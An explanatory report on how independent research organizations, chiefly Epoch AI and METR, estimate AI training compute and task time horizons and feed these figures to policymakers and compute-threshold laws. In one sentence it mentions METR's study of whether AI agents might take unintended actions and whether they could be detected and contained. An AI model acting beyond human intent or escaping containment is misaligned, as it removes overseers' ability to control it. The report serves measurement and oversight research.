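# How independent research organizations turn AI trend data into evidence for policymakers

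## Who supplies governments with data on AI progress

Governments get much of their evidence on how fast artificial intelligence is advancing from research organizations outside both the state and the AI companies. Four that come up often are Epoch AI, METR, RAND, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Together, they measure the chips and computation used in AI systems, test what the systems can do, and write up the results for policymakers.

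Officials need this help because chatting with a model reveals little about AI progress. A few minutes of conversation show how a model handles short questions, and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) mostly handle those well, so this year's model can feel much like last year's. The larger changes show up in agents, systems in which a model works on a computer for a long stretch, writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Judging such work takes someone who can set a realistic task, recognize a correct result, and know how long a specialist would need. Few government offices have those people to spare. METR used to list finding new security holes in software, and fixes for them, among the things AI systems would probably do at some point. It has since removed that item because AI systems can now do it. An official who had used a chatbot every day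 in the meantime could easily have missed the change.

AI developers publish their own figures and know their systems better than anyone. But they also sell the models, use them to raise money, and have views on how governments should regulate them. They choose which tests to report and under what conditions. METR argues that the world therefore needs independent institutions to analyze the evidence, though METR is such an institution and has some interest in that conclusion. Officials also hear about some developments late. CSET (2026) describes the automation of AI research as increasingly central to conversations among AI insiders but largely absent from policy discussions.

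### The four organizations

Epoch AI mainly produces data. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who gathered details of several hundred machine-learning models. The success of a 2022 paper on training compute, the total computation used to train a model, led them to found an organization, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Its impact report for 2025 lists 21 full-time staff and $5 million in spending (Epoch AI, 2026). Its database of models now covers more than 3,200 systems, the earliest from 1950. Epoch AI also keeps databases on chip sales, chip ownership, AI companies' finances, and large data centers, which it tracks through satellite images and permit records. Anyone may download and reuse the data.

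Few officials will open a spreadsheet of 3,200 rows, so Epoch AI also publishes its findings in shorter forms. In 2025 it published 38 "data insights", nearly three times as many as the year before. Each is a short investigation with one main graph and one takeaway, which Epoch intends as an accessible source for others to cite. The number of longer reports and papers it published fell by 30%, to 14. In October 2025 it added the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score by combining its results on at least four tests from a pool of more than three dozen.

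METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests AI agents. According to AI Engineer's directory entry *AI evaluation and safety research*, Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and it took its current name in 2023. METR lists 25 technical and 7 operations staff, in addition to leadership and policy staff. Of METR's work, officials are most likely to see the time horizon, which is the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR also assesses the risks of particular companies' systems and investigates incidents. More recently, it has studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them.

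RAND is older and far larger than Epoch AI. It began in 1946 as a research project of the U.S. Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It has eight offices on three continents and runs four "federally funded research and development centers", independent bodies that do research for the U.S. government and advise its leaders. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report expenses of $544 million for the year to September 2025, roughly a hundred times Epoch AI's spending, and show that 92% of its U.S. contract and grant revenue came from federal agencies. A total of 2,296 people worked for RAND at some point in 2022, according to a tax return hosted by ProPublica. RAND says that clients and grantmakers largely set its research questions, though donations pay for work that is too new or too urgent for a client to have commissioned.

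AI is a small part of all this. The main unit for it, the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), has a little over 75 people, going by a RAND job advertisement. Its output is chiefly policy research, on subjects such as the electricity that AI will need, the protection of frontier models against theft, and the use of computing power as an instrument of policy. RAND does some measuring too: CAST works out the computational needs of frontier AI, and it runs Canary, a joint initiative with METR that evaluates the biological risks of frontier models. A second unit prepares officials by rehearsal. It has run hundreds of simulations, the "Day After" games, in which policymakers and others work through disruptions caused by advanced AI, as RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds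 of mental work.)

CSET has written for government readers since it was founded at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service in early 2019. CSET's *Our Team* lists 49 staff and 7 non-resident fellows and affiliates, and the staff includes data scientists, a translation manager and specialists on China. CSET's *Who We Are* mentions nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, English translations of significant foreign documents on AI, and the Emerging Technology Observatory, a set of public data tools that includes a map of the supply chain for advanced chips. CSET also delivers much of its work in person. It reported 93 publications in 2024 and 200 briefings to decision-makers in government and industry.

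### Inputs, test results and effects

All four organizations publish different kinds of numbers about AI, and a reader who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion from a correct figure. Epoch AI divides its work into drivers, progress and impacts, or more plainly, inputs, test results and effects.

Inputs are the computation, chips, electricity, money and staff that developers use to make and run AI. Epoch AI estimates, for instance, that Amazon and Anthropic's data center at New Carlisle cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Outsiders can often estimate inputs without the developer's help, since a building of that size is visible from orbit and needs permits. But inputs are an imperfect measure of what AI can do, because two companies with equal computing power can produce quite different models, or one may use most of its chips to serve customers.

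Most test results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. FrontierMath Tier 4, which Epoch AI completed in 2025, consists of 50 research-level mathematics problems, 48 of them private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. By January 2026, AI models had collectively solved 17 of the 48. Epoch AI was already developing another benchmark, made of problems that mathematicians have not yet solved, to keep tracking progress as Tier 4 saturates. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. Epoch AI calls benchmark tests one of the most straightforward ways to measure improvement in AI, but also an ephemeral one.

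Effects are what happens once people use the systems, such as faster or slower work, changed jobs and weapons purchases. They matter most to governments and are the hardest to measure. METR ran a randomized trial of how early-2025 AI tools changed the productivity of experienced software developers, which 3Blue1Brown's *METR* lists among the group's main works. Epoch AI polls the public on how it uses AI. CSET reviewed nearly 3,000 Chinese defense contract awards related to AI to find out who supplies the People's Liberation Army. None of this information could have come from a benchmark. A model may pass every test of legal reasoning and law firms may still not use it, perhaps because no insurer will cover its mistakes.

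Some figures that look like observed effects are outputs of economic models. Epoch AI's GATE model describes how investment in AI could increase automation, which then pays for more investment. Under its assumptions, the economy grows explosively while over a fifth of yearly output is reinvested in AI. Nobody has observed these results, and Epoch AI says the model still needs to be calibrated against real-world data.

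Other figures combine two kinds of measurement, such as cost and test scores. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of getting a model to perform at a fixed level on a test has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the level chosen. Because the range is so wide, readers should be told which level a quoted value refers to.

### The units and the arithmetic

Computation comes in FLOP, floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic step on two numbers. To multiply three pairs of numbers and add up the results takes three multiplications and two additions, so 5 FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a 5 followed by 26 zeros. An H100 chip performs at best about 10¹⁵ such steps a second and would need some 16,000 years for the job, which is why developers use tens of thousands of chips at once. (FLOP is an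 amount. The similar-looking FLOP/s, often written FLOPS, is a speed, and the two are easy to confuse.)

Many AI trends are exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by about the same factor each year. This growth can be stated as the yearly factor or as a doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double if it keeps growing at the fitted rate. A doubling time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2 to the power 12/T. A quantity that doubles every 4 months therefore doubles three times a year and grows 8-fold, while one that doubles every 7 months doubles about 1.7 times a year and grows about 3.3-fold. The difference compounds, so over three years the first grows 512-fold and the second about 35-fold.

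Charts of exponential growth usually have a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. On an ordinary scale, if the bar for Grok 4's training compute were 10 centimeters high, the bar for a model with a thousandth of that compute would be a tenth of a millimeter high, too small to see. A logarithmic scale can show both, and it turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. But the straight line makes the growth look gradual, even though each tenfold step adds far more computation than all the steps below it combined.

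A confidence interval shows how uncertain a score is by giving the range of values compatible with the data under the method used. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 problems, a score of 40%. If the problems are a fair sample of their kind, the 95% interval runs from about 28% to 54%. A second model that solves 25 of the 50 has an interval from about 37% to 63%. The two ranges overlap a good deal, so the scores are weak evidence that the second model is better.

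Growth rates also have uncertainty intervals. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. A 90% interval is narrower than a 95% interval from the same data, so it matters which one an organization reports. The estimate is equivalent to a doubling time of about 5.2 months, with a range of 4.6 to 6. The difference compounds, so after three years compute would have grown 64 times at the low end of the interval and 216 times at the high end.

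### From measurement to official document

A figure on AI progress usually changes form several times before it reaches an official. For training compute, Epoch AI first estimates how many FLOP were used to train each model. A curve fitted to many such estimates gives a growth rate of 5 times a year. That rate then goes into a chart or a brief, such as a data insight, a RAND paper, a CSET briefing or a think tank's report. Official documents then cite it, often in a single sentence.

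One organization may collect the data and another present it to policymakers. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center told Epoch AI that a report on Germany's strategy for AI computing had relied heavily on Epoch's database of computing clusters to compare the country with the rest of the world, and that the report had informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Epoch AI chose this testimonial for its own impact report, so it is hardly neutral evidence of influence, but it does illustrate this division of work. Staff at Stanford's AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field, use Epoch's material in the same way. Epoch AI also briefs some legislators directly, and METR gives technical help to the European AI Office under contract.

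Data from research organizations can end up in official documents, which carry more authority than the original spreadsheet. Epoch AI lists a Federal Reserve note and the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* among the publications that refer to its work. By 2021, CSET could point to citations by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service. Later writers tend to cite the official document rather than the database behind it, so if a figure's interval or unit was dropped before it reached that document, they have no reason to look for it.

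## Training compute: how it is estimated and what it can tell an official

Laws use training compute more than any other measure of AI progress. The European Union and two US states use a fixed threshold, measured in FLOP, to decide which models fall under their rules for the most advanced AI. But many developers do not publish how much compute they used to train their models, so officials usually see an outsider's estimate.

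### Two methods and a worked example

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a sum, which comes to 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP per parameter. The total of 6 gives the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a part of its database documentation:

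training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains the model on the same text several times, each pass counts toward the compute estimate. Some models send each token through only part of the network (a design called mixture of experts), and for these only the active part counts.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

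Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI considers 30 to 50% typical for large runs. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists published values including 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

OpenAI disclosed that one version of its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia's V100. Multiplying that by 86,400 seconds a day, a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Epoch AI also had to assume how precisely the chips stored each number, since chips run much faster at low precision. For the medical model MedBERT, missing details of this kind could change the estimate by a factor of 4.

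Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because that requires no guess about utilization. Data on utilization is scarce, and when Epoch AI analyzed what drives the growth of training compute, it had estimates for only 22 models.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, to estimate its training compute by both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. For the hardware method, Meta reported about 30.8 million hours of H100 time, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ seconds. At a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the chips could have done 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, they would have done 4.4 × 10²⁵, about 16% more than the operation count. The two methods agree if utilization was 34%, which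 is within the usual range.

When a developer discloses neither data nor hardware, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to find the compute that would normally go with the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI applied it to models with known compute while leaving them out of the fit. Its estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it left out only that model, and 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

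| Method | Information needed | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations | Parameters and tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware, at 30 to 50% utilization | Chip type and chip-hours | 3.3 to 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Benchmark scores | Test results only | 2.6 or 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The highest of these estimates is about twice the lowest, and all of them are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Estimates for other models were less accurate. Across all its tests, Epoch AI's benchmark method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ from its benchmark scores. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

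### Models whose makers disclose nothing

Each entry in Epoch AI's database has a confidence grade. According to Epoch AI, the true value should lie, nine times out of ten, within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. Its example of a speculative estimate is GPT-4, for which it relied on secondhand reports about chips and training time. Taken literally, a factor of 31 around the central estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ runs from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶. (Epoch AI's separate list of the largest models puts the GPT-4 estimate one grade higher.)

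That list matters most to regulators because it covers the models that Epoch AI believes used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Of its 33 entries, only 9 have the top grade for precision, and none of those comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Another 8 have no compute estimate, but Epoch AI includes them because they perform well and their developers own enough chips. Of the 25 models with an estimate, 6 are at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or below, so they would drop off the list if their estimates were modestly too high. One of these is Inflection-2.5. Its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, below the threshold. Epoch AI included it anyway because it assumed the model took at least as much compute as the weaker Inflection-2.

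Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It infers this range from a comment by Anthropic that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Even Epoch AI's pages can imply different values for the same model. The list gives GPT-4.5 as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In an estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The low figures with 30% utilization give about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the high ones with 50% give about 7 × 10²⁶. Based on these hardware assumptions, GPT-4.5 quite possibly used well over 10²⁶ FLOP, although the list puts it below that level.

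In late 2026 the list still had no model newer than mid-2025, and even Grok 4 was missing. An official who quotes 33 as the current number of models above 10²⁵ is therefore using a count more than a year old.

### How fast training compute grows

To find a growth rate, Epoch AI plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its date and fits a straight line, whose slope corresponds to a yearly growth factor. It then repeats the fit on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to see how much the slope varies. Its 2024 analysis shows that the result depends a good deal on which models are included.

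| Models included | Period, to May 2024 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Ten largest at any time | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | from 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | from 2018 | 3.3× | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| All notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 |
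| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |

"Notable" models are widely cited, widely used, historically important or the best on some recognized test. The highest rate in the table, 9.5, comes from a period when language models started small and caught up with the rest of the field, so it is a poor guide to later years. The AlphaGo systems, which played the board game Go, used so much compute for their time that including just two of them makes growth after 2018 look slower.

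Epoch AI recommended summarizing the growth in training compute as 4 to 5 times a year. As a check, it projected forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 times a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is between the two.

The current figures are similar. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts growth in training compute at 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI still put it at 5 times a year in late 2026, and it attributes the growth to more chips, longer training and better processors. "Frontier" here means the models trained with the most compute, though most readers will take it to mean the most capable.

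xAI released Grok 4, which was trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in July 2025. If the largest known training run had kept growing 5-fold a year, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but in September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest. Either developers are no longer increasing their largest runs as quickly, or they haven't disclosed enough for outsiders to notice the increase. We can't tell which from public data, so the rate of 5 times a year is better evidence about 2020 to 2025 than about 2026.

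### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training compute has practical advantages for a regulator. It is a single number that a developer can calculate from its own records. The developer also knows it roughly in advance, because it has to decide how many chips to reserve before starting a months-long run, so a legal duty can take effect before the model reaches the public. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test, and they go out of date. Compute also tracks capability to some extent, and in 2024 Epoch AI called it "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have."

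The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from Biden's last weeks in office, also used 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold.

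The American threshold is ten times the European one, but at a growth rate of 5 times a year, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶. Its central projection is about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, though the 2030 figure ranges from 61 in a cautious scenario to 528 in an aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028.

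These numbers also depend on what counts as a separate model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that counted every such variant separately would cover many more models. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

### Why more compute need not mean a more capable model

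An official cannot assume that a model trained with more compute is more capable, and therefore more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was nonetheless better at many useful tasks, including coding.

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of text. In post-training, the developer uses examples and rewards to make it better at particular kinds of work. Most developers once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training methods produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that these methods gave the same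 performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because larger models need longer experiments and competitors were pressing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Earlier GPT models had each taken about 100 times the compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP.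 Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although it compared each pair on the tests that mattered at the time. An official following only compute might have missed these gains and concluded that progress at OpenAI had stalled.

In the same 2025 analysis, Epoch AI predicted that the reversal would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. Its list of the largest models has no 2026 figures to check these predictions against.

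The comparison also depends on what "training compute" includes. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. When a large model writes training text for a small one, Epoch AI leaves open whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

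The training compute figure does not include the computation a model uses when it answers. A model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it writes, so a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering uses about 100 times the computation of one that answers in 100. The extra computation can raise the score considerably. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its first reasoning model, o1, solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition with one attempt at each. With the same training compute, it solved 93% when OpenAI drew 1,000 answers per problem and selected among them with a scoring program. Epoch AI does not use its benchmark method on reasoning models because their scores may have a different relationship to training compute.

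Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That uncertainty compounds over time. If a capability took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, three years later it would take about 4 × 10²³ at the central estimate, 7 × 10²² at the fast end and 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the slow end. All three are below the European threshold, so a developer could match a model that the law presumes to be risky with one that it does not.

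Models released around the same time also differ in how well they perform for a given amount of compute. In Epoch AI's test of its benchmark method, DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with 4.6 times its actual compute.

### The case for a threshold as a first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker used evidence of this kind to argue that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for governments to rely on it. Defenders of thresholds accept much of the evidence but dispute her conclusion. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in the same year that compute should serve as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, which would then inform decisions about safeguards. Some errors are acceptable in such a filter. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork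 and testing, and the testing then shows that the model is harmless.

The European law largely fits this description. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The Commission may also change the threshold. The American order of 2023 set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It was 10²³, a thousandth of the general one, so the drafters did not think that all models trained with the same compute were equally dangerous.

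I find the filter argument persuasive only if the threshold is low enough, because a filter cannot correct for the models it misses. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than 3 times its compute, or less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. These included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, both from early 2025. The European threshold would have caught most of these models, while a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed them and caught Grok-3. The higher threshold spares more developers, but on these estimates it would have missed several of the models that a regulator most wanted to examine.

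Poor outside estimates of training compute are a bigger problem for choosing a threshold than for enforcing it. Officials choosing a threshold have to predict how many models it will cover, and they depend on data like Epoch AI's to do that. For enforcement, the law can require each developer to report its own total, which it already knows.

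## How METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete

Measuring what a model can do, rather than how much computation went into it, requires testing it on tasks. METR's time horizon is one way to summarize the results.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure because benchmarks saturate quickly and their scores have no common scale. A typical benchmark can't usefully compare GPT-2, from 2019, with a 2025 model, because either GPT-2 would score close to zero or the newer model would find the test far too easy. Tasks that take people anywhere from seconds to many hours can put both models on one scale. METR times people on such tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and calculates the task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

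### Timing people

METR drew the original 170 tasks from three suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Human time per task | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's work |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research engineering |

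One of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a file of commands). A nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies. All the tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results.

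To measure task length, METR contracted professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. They generally received the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR timed their attempts. The paper uses more than 800 of these timed attempts, called human baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR had no human baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated the length of those tasks.

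If several people completed a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For times of 1 hour and 4 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2.5. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that ordinary averages would have made the task times about 25% longer.

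METR leaves out failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes people, and on HCAST and RE-Bench people failed in 272 of 558 attempts. The note's justification is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But someone who works for five hours without success has shown that the task can take more than five hours. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

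### Testing the models and fitting a curve

METR connects each model to a harness, the software that lets the model run commands and see the results, and first tries the setup on a small set of practice tasks. The model then attempts each test task several times. The original paper reports about eight attempts per task, while *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for new results, now lists six. Each attempt has a time limit and a token limit. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment fails and staff check suspicious successes by hand.

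METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, it sets a pass mark at the level of human performance. For a RE-Bench task, this is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results, using this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and converts 0 into one half. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and the model has a 50% chance of success, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable.

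METR gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n so that no one family dominates the result. A family of 16 therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

A model can fail at tasks shorter than its time horizon and succeed at longer ones, because the horizon comes from a fitted curve. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the paper and still completed several tasks that take people over four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* loosely describes the measure as the longest task a model can complete, which would give o3 a horizon of over four hours. The 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

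### A worked example with Claude Opus 4.5

On the original suite, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two values are enough to reconstruct the whole curve. The formula is easier to use in an equivalent form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

For p to be 80%, (t/h)^β has to be 1/4. With t = 27 and h = 289, this gives β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 = 0.585.

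For a one-hour task, (60/289)^0.585 is 0.40, so the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.40), or 71%. For a 16-hour (960-minute) task, (960/289)^0.585 is 2.02, so the predicted chance is 1/(1 + 2.02), or 33%.

The same steps give a β of 0.815 for GPT-5, using METR's values of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as relayed in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

| Human time for the task | Opus 4.5, predicted success | GPT-5, predicted success |
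|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 39% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 17% |

Opus 4.5 has more than twice the horizon of GPT-5, but the two are nearly equal on tasks of up to an hour, so almost all of the gain is on long tasks. The data are also thinnest for these, because only 14 of the 170 tasks take people eight hours or more. The estimated 33% success rate on 16-hour tasks therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

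METR doesn't publish horizons at 99%, although many uses of AI require that kind of reliability. A METR note estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%, and every model's horizon would come out as zero.

### The trend and its doubling times

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, and retested 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release. METR calculated them before March, when it corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%.

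| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 hours |
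| Claude Mythos Preview | (tested March 2026) | at least 16 hours | |

METR estimates the growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of frontier models' horizons against their release dates, much as Epoch AI does for training compute. In the 2025 paper, the line ran from GPT-2, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3. It gave a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

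METR's later doubling times are shorter, and they depend on which models and which tasks it includes.

| First year included | Original suite | Enlarged suite | Yearly growth, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

On both suites, the doubling time is shorter when the trend line starts in a later year, so the enlarged suite cannot be the only reason for the faster growth. On the enlarged suite, the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 have almost the same horizon (3.5 and 3.6 minutes). Starting the line in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out this flat stretch.

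Changing the tasks made the trend even steeper. The horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it did not follow a strict rule when selecting them. The row for 2019 barely changes because METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them.

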